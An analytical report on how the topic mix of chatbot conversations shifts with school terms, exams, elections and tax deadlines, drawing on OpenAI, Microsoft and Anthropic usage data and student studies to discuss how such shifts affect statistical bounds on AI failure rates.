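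The report also describes a weekly cycle in which coursework messages rise on Sunday evenings, before the school week begins. Use of Syntea, the university learning assistant, is lowest on Sundays. Both findings can be true, since Syntea's figures cover the whole day and a different group of students. Logs sampled only on Sunday evenings would poorly represent the rest of the weekend.

Students account for nearly all of the school cycle. From January 1 to July 16, OpenAI counted about 1.9 million messages in which educators worked on tasks such as report cards and lesson plans, or under 70,000 a week. Messages about report cards may well rise sharply at certain times of year, but they would have to increase enormously to become a noticeable part of the overall mix.

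OpenAI wrote the report partly to promote ChatGPT to schools, and it covers only one change of season. Its hourly chart of coursework's share of US messages runs from January 5 to July 19, 2026, so it includes the end of the school year and the first weeks of summer, but not the return in autumn. ChatGPT's user base has tended to grow, which would make a summer drop look smaller than it is. Weekly figures for a second year would show how much of the change recurs.

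### What the monthly OpenAI Signals data can show

OpenAI also publishes a longer record, OpenAI Signals, which tracks the topics of messages month by month. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and includes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. Version 3.0 uses a million messages a month (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). A language model gives each message one of 23 labels without any person reading the messages, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics before it releases the data.

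With a million messages, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for a topic with 10% of traffic is only 0.03 percentage points. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular message was in the sample. The noise affects small groups more than large topics.

How OpenAI groups the labels is a bigger obstacle to studying the school cycle. Tutoring or teaching is one of the 23 labels, but OpenAI combines it with how-to advice, creative ideas, and health and fitness under "practical guidance", so the published files contain no monthly tutoring share. Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025, including the summer months, but tutoring could still have fallen sharply in summer if the other labels kept the group in first place.

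Signals also excludes anyone who hasn't declared an age of at least 18. About 80% of American high school students reported using AI tools by early 2025, so the data leaves out many of the people whose year follows the school calendar most closely. In a separate OpenAI analysis, people aged 18 to 21 sent around 30% of homework messages, so most came from people outside the usual college ages. The worldwide figures also make the school cycle harder to see, because countries start the school year at different times.

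Monthly data also hides short events. In the earlier election example, a topic's share rises from 0.5% to 5% for one day. Its average over a 30-day month is 0.65%, so the tenfold increase looks like a 30% increase. An exam week would be easier to see, but schools hold their exams in different weeks.

Signals is much better at showing trends, and some are large. From July 2024 to September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4%, and technical help, which includes programming, fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, a factor of 4.4, compared with about 2.6 for coursework when students return. A test with the July 2024 mix would therefore be less informative about September 2026 than a test with a summer mix would be about the following term. But the trend took two years, so a developer who retests every few months can follow it, whereas the school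 year changes the mix within weeks.

### Microsoft's Copilot by hour, day and month

In a Microsoft study, Costa-Gomes and colleagues randomly sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations a day from January 7 to September 25, 2025. Because the sampling was daily, the study can show cycles too short to appear in monthly data. Automated classifiers gave each conversation one of 30 topics, such as science or travel, and one of 11 intents, such as learning or planning. Both lists include a label for conversations too short or vague to classify.

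Programming ranked above games on weekdays and below it on weekends. The pattern was clear enough that the researchers could identify weekdays from these two topics alone. Their chart covers August, when many schools are closed, which suggests that the pattern comes mainly from work. On desktop computers, work and career overtook technology as the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, entertainment ranked high in the evening and late at night and dropped during business hours. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking through the night until dawn. A developer who built a test from requests sent in office hours would get too few of these conversations.

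A holiday can change what people discuss on a single day. Conversations about personal growth and wellness became more common as Valentine's Day approached, and conversations about relationships spiked on the day itself.

In the summer months, science and "language learning and translation" became less prominent, while entertainment rose in the ranking. The researchers connect this with school work. However, the language label covers both studying a language and simple requests for a translation, and tourists might make more of those requests in summer. Copilot's education topic isn't a clean measure of schoolwork either, because a question about a specific subject goes under that subject, so a chemistry problem counts as science. The study also excludes people who signed in with a school or business account, so it probably misses many students and office workers, and therefore part of the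 school and working-week cycles.

The sampling method affects how one can use these records for an annual bound. Copilot's sample had roughly the same number of conversations each day, whatever the traffic. If each weekend day had half the traffic of a weekday, weekends would make up 29% of the pooled sample but only 17% of the year's requests. A test drawn from the pool would therefore have too many weekend requests for an annual bound, though it would suit separate bounds for weekdays and weekends. OpenAI corrects for this in Signals by weighting each day's messages by that day's share of the month's traffic.

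### Why ranks can't serve as weights

Costa-Gomes and colleagues rank the topics from most to least common but don't publish their shares, and the overall failure rate can't be calculated from the ranking alone. Suppose a chatbot has three topics, and the model fails 100 times in 100,000 on the least common and once in 100,000 on the other two. If the shares are 35%, 33% and 32%, the overall failure rate is 33 per 100,000. If they are 80%, 15% and 5%, the ranking is the same but the rate is 6 per 100,000.

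Changes in rank are just as hard to interpret. Two topics with 5.0% and 5.1% of traffic can swap places after a trivial change, while the leading topic can grow from 20% to 60% and still rank first. When programming drops below games on a Saturday, the ranking shows the direction of the change but not its size. In Anthropic's daily sample of Claude conversations, which uses broader categories, the share of personal matters grows by a factor of about 1.4 on weekends.

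A rank does set a maximum for a topic's share. If a topic is tenth, nine others are at least as common, so it can't have more than 10% of the traffic. In general, a topic with rank $r$ has a share of at most $1/r$. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula accepts maximum shares, so a tester could use these. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, they would need $300{,}000/r$ prompts without a failure on the topic with rank $r$. For Copilot's 30 topics, this adds up to

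$$300{,}000 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{30}\right) \approx 1.2 \text{ million}$$

prompts. That is four times as many as a tester would need if they knew the shares.

Even this limit holds only for a ranking at one time. Most of Microsoft's charts show ranks averaged over hours, days or months, and an average rank of ten doesn't limit the average share to 10%. A topic that ranks first one day and nineteenth the next has an average rank of ten, but it could make up most of the traffic on the first day.

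### Separating the season from the trend

Programming was much more common on Copilot in January than in September, while society, culture and history became more prominent. The researchers suggest that existing users found new uses for Copilot and that newcomers had less technical interests than the developers who were using it in January. Both explanations describe trends, but some of the difference could be seasonal. The study's data can't be used to separate the two because they cover each month only once. Conversations with no clear topic were also common early in the year and became much rarer, which would have raised the shares of other topics even if people's interests had stayed the same.

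The problem can be written as a sum. Let $s_{y,m}$ be a topic's share in month $m$ of year $y$, made up of a trend $T_{y,m}$ and a seasonal effect $C_m$ that is the same every year:

$$s_{y,m} = T_{y,m} + C_m$$

With data from January to September of one year, any set of nine shares fits the formula with no seasonal effect at all, or with no trend at all. With a second year, the analyst can subtract one September from another. The seasonal effect cancels, and what remains is a year of trend:

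$$s_{2026,9} - s_{2025,9} = T_{2026,9} - T_{2025,9}$$

The analyst can then spread that trend over the months between, subtract it from their shares and see what seasonal pattern is left.

Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. The November sample covers a single week (November 13 to 20, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation*), which is term time in most countries. If the number of other conversations stayed constant, the number of coursework conversations fell by 42%, which would be a plausible effect of the winter break. If the number of coursework conversations stayed constant instead, all other conversations grew by 72% in three months. Anthropic's explanation combines a drop in coursework with growth in other conversations, so it falls between these two extremes.

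Comparing different times of year can also make a seasonal difference look like a trend. Rijo's figures for Signals run from July 2024, during the northern school holidays, to September 2026, when most students are back in class. Practical guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1% over that period. Suppose tutoring makes up 10% of messages in September and 60% of it disappears in July. Practical guidance would then be 28.1% in September and 23.5% in July of the same year, without any trend. The seasonal difference among adults worldwide is probably smaller, but even a modest difference could account for a rise of two points. The fall in writing from 34.1% to 21.4% is much harder to explain this way.

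A change in method can have a similar effect. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample from 300,000 messages to a million. The restated share of messages unrelated to work starts at 48.4% in July 2024, while the original study, by Chatterji and colleagues, had 53% a month earlier. The revision alone could therefore account for most of the five-point difference between the original study's 73% for June 2025 and the restated 67.8% for September 2026, which might otherwise look like people returning to work after the summer.

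The 27 months of Signals data contain three Julys, Augusts and Septembers and two of every other month. That is enough to estimate a seasonal effect for each of the seven broad topics, provided the effect is roughly the same each year. It may not be, since the summer gap in US ChatGPT activity went from more than 50% in 2024 to nothing in 2025. An analyst who averaged the 2023 and 2024 gaps would have predicted a large slump in summer 2025. Because the Signals data cover three summers, an analyst can estimate the effect from the first two and check it against the third before relying on it for a period bound.

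## How students' requests change near exams

OpenAI's counts show how much the number of coursework messages falls in summer, but not whether the requests themselves change near exams. If they do, the failure rate on coursework may change too (a within-topic change). To find out, researchers need the text of the conversations and a record of what the students had due that week. A few small studies have one or both.

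### Surges before exams

The clearest daily record comes from *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (Dange and Lopez, 2026). In autumn 2024, 47 students in a modern physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington sent 1,642 requests to the course's chatbot. The two busiest days in early September had 19 and 16 requests. The count reached 57 on September 20 and 92 on September 26, the day of the first exam.

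Traffic around later exams was less predictable. The second exam brought 87 requests, but the third and the final brought only 37 and 38. The second-busiest day of the semester, with 88 requests, had no exam and fell during a module on astrophysics and cosmology. A developer who predicted traffic from the first two exams would have missed that peak and expected more than twice as many requests on the day of the final as there were.

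Most of the extra cost of running the bot on the two exam days came from the number of requests. The cost per request was 8.7 cents on the first day and 10.0 cents on the second, compared with 8.2 cents over the whole semester. Dange and Lopez suggest that students sent longer or more complex questions on the days when the bot cost most to run, but each request also included the bot's instructions and course material, so cost is a poor guide to how much students typed. Before analyzing the content, the researchers removed the timestamps and discarded messages of under 20 characters. The content analysis therefore doesn't show whether exam-day questions differed from the rest, and it leaves out the very short messages that students in a hurry might send.

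*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* describes a computer science assistant that served three courses at the Colorado School of Mines. The rise in questions before exams differed between the courses. (The paper reports that questions fell during the fall break, but its data are from spring 2024.) Operating systems students asked little for most of the semester, then sent more than 600 questions at their peak before exams. They more often asked about recalling and understanding concepts, while students in the introductory course more often wanted help applying and analyzing them. The assistant's mix of questions could therefore shift before exams even if no student changed how they asked.

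In *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025), 48 students' use of a course tool spiked around assignment deadlines and exam periods. Instructors interviewed for *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also said use rose before exams and deadlines.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 US undergraduates. Course tools record only what students choose to ask them, but these histories also include requests about job applications and personal problems. The 10,536 messages run from December 2022 to January 2024. Use surged around midterms and finals and fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays. The students donated their histories afterwards, so the study can have had little influence on what they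 typed.

Ammari and colleagues sorted the messages into 42 kinds and counted each kind for every student and week. Combined with exam dates, these counts could show whether students ask for different things before exams. But the researchers used them to predict how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week, and their model has no variable for the academic calendar. Its strongest predictor of heavier use was the number of times ChatGPT had apologized. The researchers infer that students come back when the chatbot admits its mistakes. An approaching exam could produce the same pattern, because a student who is revising hard sees more apologies this week and still has to revise next week. The researchers acknowledge that a heavy assignment period could affect their results.

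When students work depends on the kind of university. At the German distance university in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, students used the Syntea assistant mainly between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Part-time students used it relatively more in the evenings and on weekends than full-time students did. In the Colorado courses, use stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. throughout the semester, so late-night questions aren't necessarily a sign of exam pressure. The Syntea data cover only February 2025, chosen partly to reduce seasonal distortions, so they can't show what happens near exams. They also count each student at most once an hour, so a student who sends 50 messages in an hour counts the same as one who sends a single message.

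### Shorter and more urgent messages

Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, compared students' messages in normal and peak weeks. They sampled 100 conversations from each of five datasets. Four datasets came from optional tools that guided students with questions and hints, set practice questions or helped them reflect on their progress. The fifth, StudyChat, came from a computer science course in which students used a general-purpose assistant for their weekly assignments.

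For the optional tools, messages were 36% to 96% shorter in peak weeks, and signs of panic were 1% to 19% more common. These signs include words such as "urgent", repeated questions, capital letters and strings of exclamation marks. The researchers also chart five other behavioral indicators but don't state the size of the change for those.

A 96% fall in length is large enough to cut a 50-word message to two words. The rise in panic is small by comparison. If 5% of messages show signs of panic in a normal week, a 19% increase raises that to about 6%. Some of the shortening may reflect a change of activity. One tool sets questions from past medical sciences exams, and students can answer a practice question in far fewer words than they need to explain what they don't understand.

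Kobler and colleagues also combined five changes into a pressure index from 0 to 1. It rises with signs of panic, blunter requests for answers, use between midnight and 6 a.m., conversations with only one question, and lower engagement with the replies. A second index measures how concentrated a tool's use was over the semester.

| Tool | Course | Concentration of use | Pressure index |
|---|---|---|---|
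| DrMattTabolism (optional) | Biochemistry, first half | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DrNucleicAlice (optional) | Biochemistry, second half | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| MEDS2004 (optional) | Medical sciences | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| OLiMent (optional) | Data science | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| StudyChat (part of weekly work) | Computer science | 0.39 | Not calculated |

The shifts are modest on this scale, although a chart in the appendix shows them slightly higher, at 0.19 to 0.24. The most concentrated optional tool had one of the lowest pressure scores, and the least concentrated had the highest. Four tools are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to assume that requests change more when volume surges more.

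The researchers set the index's weights from their teaching experience and, unlike with their other language-model measures, didn't check the index against human ratings. They defined the peak as the week with the most use, whether or not it had an exam. In most of these courses it probably did, but the physics bot shows that a busy day can have another cause. Students who opened a tool only in the peak week have no normal week for comparison, so the results describe the more regular users. The sample also excluded conversations of fewer than four messages, so if the researchers calculated the index from that sample, it leaves out conversations with just one question and one answer.

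### Optional tools and weekly coursework

Students' use of the optional tools was concentrated in a single week, which accounted for 41% of the semester's use of OLiMent and 60% of that of DrNucleicAlice. StudyChat had no significant spikes, but 92% of its conversations were mainly attempts to get answers, compared with 66.5% for the optional tools. Only 2% were exploratory, compared with 15.5% for the optional tools.

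Kobler and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to whether a tool was optional or part of the course. But StudyChat also answered questions directly, while several of the optional tools were designed to withhold answers, so students may have asked StudyChat for answers more often simply because they got them. ChatGPT answers directly, as StudyChat did, but students can ignore it until exam week, as they could the optional tools, so neither pattern necessarily holds for it. Without a pressure index for StudyChat, it is also unclear whether the kinds of requests students made there changed near deadlines or stayed the same all semester.

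*How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compares StudyChat with a chatbot used for ungraded practice in fluid mechanics. Questions about how to carry out a task were the most common kind in both, and made up a larger share in StudyChat, where the coursework was graded. This fits the idea that students ask for more practical help when their work is graded. But the two courses also differed in subject, country and chatbot, and the study compares types of work rather than dates.

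### Answer-seeking near deadlines

A much larger study gives a more favorable picture of exam preparation. In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped 113,255 sessions with a tutoring chatbot, from 200 classes at ten institutions, into four types. Exam-driven sessions, concentrated in the final weeks, made up 31.2% of the total. Compared with the routine sessions typical of the first half of the semester, they had slightly fewer words per message (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly less copy-pasting (by 0.15). Kobler and colleagues report a much larger fall in message length. Chen and colleagues conclude that students often wanted broad help with learning rather than ready-made answers.

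The low level of copy-pasting is partly a result of the method. Sessions were grouped by both date and amount of copied text, so a session full of pasted questions in the last week would probably count as "shallow" instead of exam-driven. The timing of the shallow sessions is better evidence. These sessions, 10.4% of the total, were spread fairly evenly over the semester, which suggests no large increase in answer-seeking before exams. However, students who wanted quick answers may have gone to a general chatbot, and the study has no data on that. Fewer students used the tutor as the semester went on, but those who did used it more, so a difference between early and late requests can come from a change in who is asking.

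Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, tested this more directly with 962 prompts from the weekly journals of 105 first-year software engineering students in Sydney. They counted a prompt as full delegation if the student handed over the task without contributing anything, for example by pasting in the assignment brief. Full delegation made up 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a quiz, deadline or project demonstration, and 13.3% in other weeks. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for multiple prompts coming from the same student. Of the 27 students who kept journals most regularly, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven showed no change.

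A teacher may care most about whether the typical student changes, but the overall failure rate depends on the share of all prompts that are delegated, whoever sends them. The rise in that share from 13.3% to 19.8% is therefore the more relevant figure here. This estimate is very uncertain, because a few heavy users could have produced the rise and another class would have different heavy users.

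The stage of the project affected students' requests more than the deadlines did. Between week 4 and week 9 of a single course, prompts exploring possible designs fell from 48% to 4.5% of the total, while requests to look up facts or instructions rose from 11% to 53%, even though week 9 had no deadline. A developer who compared only exam weeks with holidays would miss this change.

### What is known about the answers

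None of these studies compared the quality or safety of a chatbot's answers during exam periods with those in other weeks. Shorter messages could lead to more mistakes because they give the model less context, but they could also be simpler questions that it answers well.

The Colorado researchers came closest to measuring quality. They checked a sample of 600 responses by hand and judged 92.3% correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or not closely relevant, and 2.2% wrong. The sample contained only about 13 wrong answers, too few to compare error rates between periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,100 independent answers from each period.

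Ammari and colleagues labeled ChatGPT's apologies and inconsistent answers, and these labels could be used to compare how often each occurred in exam weeks and ordinary weeks. This would be a rough measure of failures, since ChatGPT often apologized only after a student had pointed out a mistake. Students in a hurry might notice fewer mistakes, which would make exam-week answers look better than they were.

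Rare failures would be much harder to study this way. Williams and colleagues found disallowed self-harm content from GPT-5.4 at a rate of 3.7 in 100,000. At that rate, 10,536 replies, about the size of the donated ChatGPT record, would contain 0.4 such failures on average. The 188,463 exchanges in Chen and colleagues' data would contain about seven if students discussed the same subjects with a course tutor as with ChatGPT, but they probably don't. In the Colorado courses, 1.5% of sampled questions were unrelated to the course, and both biochemistry tools were instructed to refuse other topics. The donated histories include personal conversations, such as one with a student who felt "pitiful and weak" about seeking therapy, but 36 students are too few to show whether such conversations become more common before exams.

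## What conversation logs show about elections

A national election falls on the same day for every voter, so its effect on chatbot traffic should be easy to see in a company's logs, unlike the effect of exams, which schools hold in different weeks. Anthropic has published shares of conversations for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 midterms, and OpenAI has published a few counts for 2024.

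### Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Anthropic reported that election activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The 2026 figures cover one week in September and Election Day. For the September figures, Anthropic randomly sampled 250,000 conversations from US use of Claude.ai, its consumer app, between September 21 and 27, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

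| Period | Politics in the broad sense | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 as a whole | – | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 vote | – | just over 1% |
| September 21–27, 2026 | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Election Day, November 3, 2026 | about 10% | over 5% |

Sampling error explains very little of the change between the two 2026 rows. A share of 0.51% is about 1,275 conversations in the September sample, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. Labeling errors could be larger. The September figures come from Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this tool to answer researchers' questions about each sampled conversation, so the measured share depends on how the researchers word the question.

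If every conversation about elections also counts as political, other political subjects, such as immigration or the budget, made up 5.24% of conversations in September and about 5% on Election Day. Elections and voting therefore account for practically all of the increase in the share of political conversations.

The share of conversations about elections rose at least twofold in 2024 and about tenfold in 2026, but the 2024 figure is an average over several weeks and the 2026 figure is for Election Day alone. The increase on Election Day 2024 may have been just as large. In October 2026, a developer with only the 2024 figures might have doubled September's share and expected about 1% of conversations to concern elections. The share on Election Day was more than five times that, so a failure-rate bound calculated from the 1% estimate could have been far too low for that day.

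### Requests about low-profile contests

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote when they asked about judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) similarly said they relied on chatbots for races further down the ballot, which get less news coverage.

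A model also has less published material to draw on for these races. One of the voters, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, went through his whole ballot with ChatGPT one evening in September. Even for the US Senate race, the answer he got included a caveat that ChatGPT had found less detailed material on one candidate's immigration views and had not filled the gap with standard party positions. Candidates for county office usually have much less published about them.

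If a growing share of election questions is about judges and ballot measures as the vote approaches, and the model does worse on those, the failure rate for the whole topic rises. Splitting the topic into prominent and obscure contests would account for this if the test has enough prompts on both.

Johnson's session lasted for hours. If he stayed in one chat, a log of conversations would count it once, the same as a one-line question about when the polls close, even though a long session gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. If election conversations tend to be longer than others, they make up a larger share of replies than of conversations, and a bound on failures per reply has to use their share of replies.

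### How many requests broke the rules

Anthropic also reported that in September, about 0.01% of US conversations included requests about whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% included requests that violated its election integrity policies. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that would be about 25 and 5 conversations, respectively.

Those counts may be too high. According to EconoTimes, the 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, in which case the sample probably contained about 15 requests for voting recommendations. EconoTimes doesn't say whether the 0.002% is also an upper end. If it is, the sample contained only one violation, because one case in 250,000 gives an upper limit of 2.2 per 100,000, which rounds to 0.002%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson method gives these intervals:

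| Meaning of 0.002% | Violations in the sample | Observed rate per 100,000 | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share observed | about 5 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 4.7 |
| The upper end of the interval | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.2 |

Even with five violations, the top of the interval is seven times the bottom. These intervals account only for sampling error. If the labeling model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000, it would produce five false violations. It could also miss real ones, especially if users disguised what they were doing.

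The figure is the share of traffic made up of these requests, not a failure rate, because Claude may have refused all of them. It does put an upper bound on one kind of failure, since the model can't help with more forbidden election requests than it receives.

After the vote, Anthropic wrote that misuse had "remained rare", which is compatible with a large relative increase. With five violations, about 1 in 255 election conversations broke the rules in September. If that ratio had held on Election Day, violations would have risen tenfold to about 20 per 100,000 conversations, or 1 in 5,000, which most people would still call rare. Anthropic would need about 1.1 million conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per 100,000.

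### States with May primaries and states with later ones

Traffic can change between September and November for reasons other than an election. Primary elections allow a better comparison because states hold them on different dates. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis from Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and democracy, uses these dates as a natural experiment.

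The data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which gives each topic's share of conversations by month and state. Nationally, "politics and public record" made up about half a percent of conversations in April and May 2026 and ranked 66th of 189 topics, tied with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations ended in an explanation and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, while only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

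Eleven states held congressional primaries in May. Anthropic withholds figures based on too few conversations, which left eight of the eleven with data for both months. In those eight, the average share of political conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. In 22 states with later primaries, it barely changed. The researchers then subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

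$$\text{effect} = (\text{May} - \text{April})_{8\text{ states}} - (\text{May} - \text{April})_{22\text{ states}}$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the states equally, such as national news or a new version of Claude. It leaves a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, compared with a raw increase of about 25% in the eight states. (A net rise of 0.08 points on a base of 0.4% would fit both the 0.1 and the 20%.) Excluding the states with June primaries, where campaigns were already under way in May, made no meaningful difference.

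With only eight states, a few local events could produce a rise of this size by chance. The researchers first looked at related topics that a primary shouldn't affect much: geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation. None showed a similar increase. They then repeated the calculation for all 210 topics with enough data and divided each result by its standard error, so that they could compare small and large topics. By this measure, only two topics rose more than politics in the states with May primaries. If the primaries had no effect and politics behaved like any other topic, its chance of ranking in the top three would be 3/210, or 1.4%.

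That is fairly good evidence that something political happened in those eight states in May, but weaker evidence that the primaries were the cause. A state budget dispute or a governor's scandal could also raise political conversations in one state without affecting requests for recipes. Checking other months would help more than checking other topics. If the same eight states showed no unusual rise between two months without a primary, other local politics would be a less likely explanation, but the researchers had data only for April and May.

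The researchers note that the true effect may also be larger than 20%. Google searches for "primary election" were already well above normal in the eight states in April, the baseline month, so the primaries had probably already raised the number of political conversations by then.

A monthly average also hides how high the share went around the vote. An extra 0.1 points over the 31 days of May could come from any of these patterns, if every day has the same volume and the ordinary share is 0.4%:

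| When the extra conversations took place | Share on those days | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through May | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| In one week | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| On one day | 3.5% | 8.8 |

The figure in the last row is close to the tenfold increase in election conversations on Election Day in November. A developer therefore can't determine from the study whether to adjust a period bound by a little or a lot for a primary. Daily figures for each state would make this possible, but many states would have too few political conversations in a day for Anthropic to publish them.

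### Tax questions compared with primaries

The researchers compared the primaries with the tax deadline, which fell in the same two months. Taxes made up 0.34% of Claude conversations in April and 0.14% in May. This drop of 0.2 percentage points is about twice the effect of a primary, so the researchers conclude that an election increases demand for information about half as much as the need to file taxes does.

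The tax comparison is weaker evidence than the one between states. The federal deadline applies in every state, so there is no group without it to compare against, and the tax figure is just the difference between two months. Still, the sharp rise before April 15 and the sharp drop after it in Anthropic's daily data leave little doubt that the deadline is the cause.

The two events differ more in growth ratio, which matters more to a developer who knows only the topics' shares. Tax conversations were 2.4 times as common in April as in May, while a primary increased political conversations by a factor of about 1.2.

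The monthly figures understate the tax cycle too. If Anthropic's eightfold figure for April 14 refers to the topic's share, and both analyses define the topic the same way, taxes made up about 1.1% of conversations that day, more than three times the April average. If each topic's failure rate stays fixed and no other topic grows faster, a bound from a test on May traffic would need to be multiplied by 2.4 to cover all of April and by 8 to cover April 14.

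### The forecast for November

The researchers used these results to make what they call a crude forecast for the midterms. Among states with May primaries, Oregon had the highest turnout, at about 37% of adults, and the largest rise in political conversations. The researchers expected 40% to 45% of US adults to vote in November, so they assumed that the national share of political conversations would rise by as much as Oregon's had. That would take it from about 0.5% to 0.7% and move politics from 66th place to 41st.

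Extrapolating from Oregon to the whole country is risky. Oregon's increase was the largest of eight, and the largest of several noisy estimates is likely to be partly luck. But a general election gets far more national attention than a primary with similar turnout.

Anthropic's Election Day figures of 5% and 10% don't show that the forecast of 0.7% was much too low, because they measure something different. The Economic Index counts conversations that are primarily about a topic. Anthropic's broad category includes any conversation that touches on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services. If a student asks Claude to edit an essay on immigration policy, the Index would probably classify the conversation as homework or editing, while the September analysis would count it as political. This difference in definition probably explains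 most of the gap between 0.5% in the spring and 5.75% in September, which is too large to be explained by the approaching election alone.

The narrow category and the spring topic "politics and public record" cover different requests, but they can be mistaken for one continuous series because the narrow category's September share, 0.51%, is coincidentally almost the same as the spring topic's share. The spring topic includes political requests unrelated to voting. It may also leave out some election requests that the Index files elsewhere, such as a campaign worker's request for help with a leaflet.

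The time windows also differ, since the forecast covers weeks of traffic and Anthropic's later figures cover one day. A single day at 5% raises a month's average from 0.5% to only about 0.65%, so a forecast of 0.7% for the month could be accurate even though the share on Election Day was seven times as high. That 0.65% is close to 0.7% doesn't support the forecast, because the topics differ and the days around the vote were surely busier than an ordinary day in September. A fair test would compare the forecast with the Index's own November figure for "politics and public record".

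A developer who combines such sources can make the same mistake in a failure-rate bound. If they took the narrow spring share of 0.5% as the old share and the broad Election Day share of 10% as the new one, they would get a growth ratio of 20, but the broad category grew by a factor of 1.7 and the narrow one by about 10. The topic failure rate must also use the same definition as the shares. A failure rate measured on questions about polling places is little evidence of the failure rate on essays about immigration policy, so multiplying it by the broad share of 10% would give a meaningless result.

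### OpenAI's counts

ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, but OpenAI's election figures are counts of particular responses, not shares of traffic. OpenAI (2024) reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, a website with official voting information, in the month before the 2024 US election. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources.

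OpenAI's counts work out to about 33,000 responses a day about how and where to vote before the election, and about 1 million a day about the results once voting began. The thirtyfold difference doesn't measure growth, because the two counts cover different questions in different periods, but it does show how completely the content of election requests can change within a day. Questions about who won make up almost none of any log from before the polls close. Developers know when these questions will come, but they can't put the correct answers in a test beforehand because there are no results yet.

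OpenAI didn't give the total number of US responses on the same days, so the counts can't be converted into shares of all US responses. They also depend on how well ChatGPT recognized the questions, since a request for results that didn't trigger the message isn't in the 2 million.

OpenAI also estimated that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz. This total is a poor measure of misuse because ChatGPT refused to make images of real people for any purpose, including jokes and birthday cards, and someone who tried five times counts as five requests. It can't be compared with the 0.002% of Claude conversations that broke election rules. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of US election influence operations that used its models and attracted viral engagement, but that describes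 how far such material spread, not how often people tried to produce it.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of question people bring to ChatGPT, such as how to register and where to find official results, but gives no usage counts. A new count of referrals to CanIVote.org would be hard to compare with the old one, since ChatGPT now shows voting information and live vote counts in its own answers. Google's ATLAS report on Gemini doesn't break usage down far enough to show specific political uses, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*.

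### Surveys of voters

Surveys cover people who use any chatbot, but their results vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites estimates that 8% to 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the high one from two nonprofits, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

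Other surveys asked about something slightly different:

| Survey | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | US adults, 2026 | 8% use chatbots for election information |
| Change Research | 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, May 2026 | 15% plan to seek political information from chatbots |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, April 2026 | about 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics |

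Most of the people in Pew's 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026). In the Change Research poll, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan on using a chatbot, though some may not have followed through. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) implies that up to 44% of adults use chatbots for politics at least occasionally, but "politics" covers far more than an election. The survey's margin of error, 3.4 points, is too small to explain the difference from Pew's 8%.

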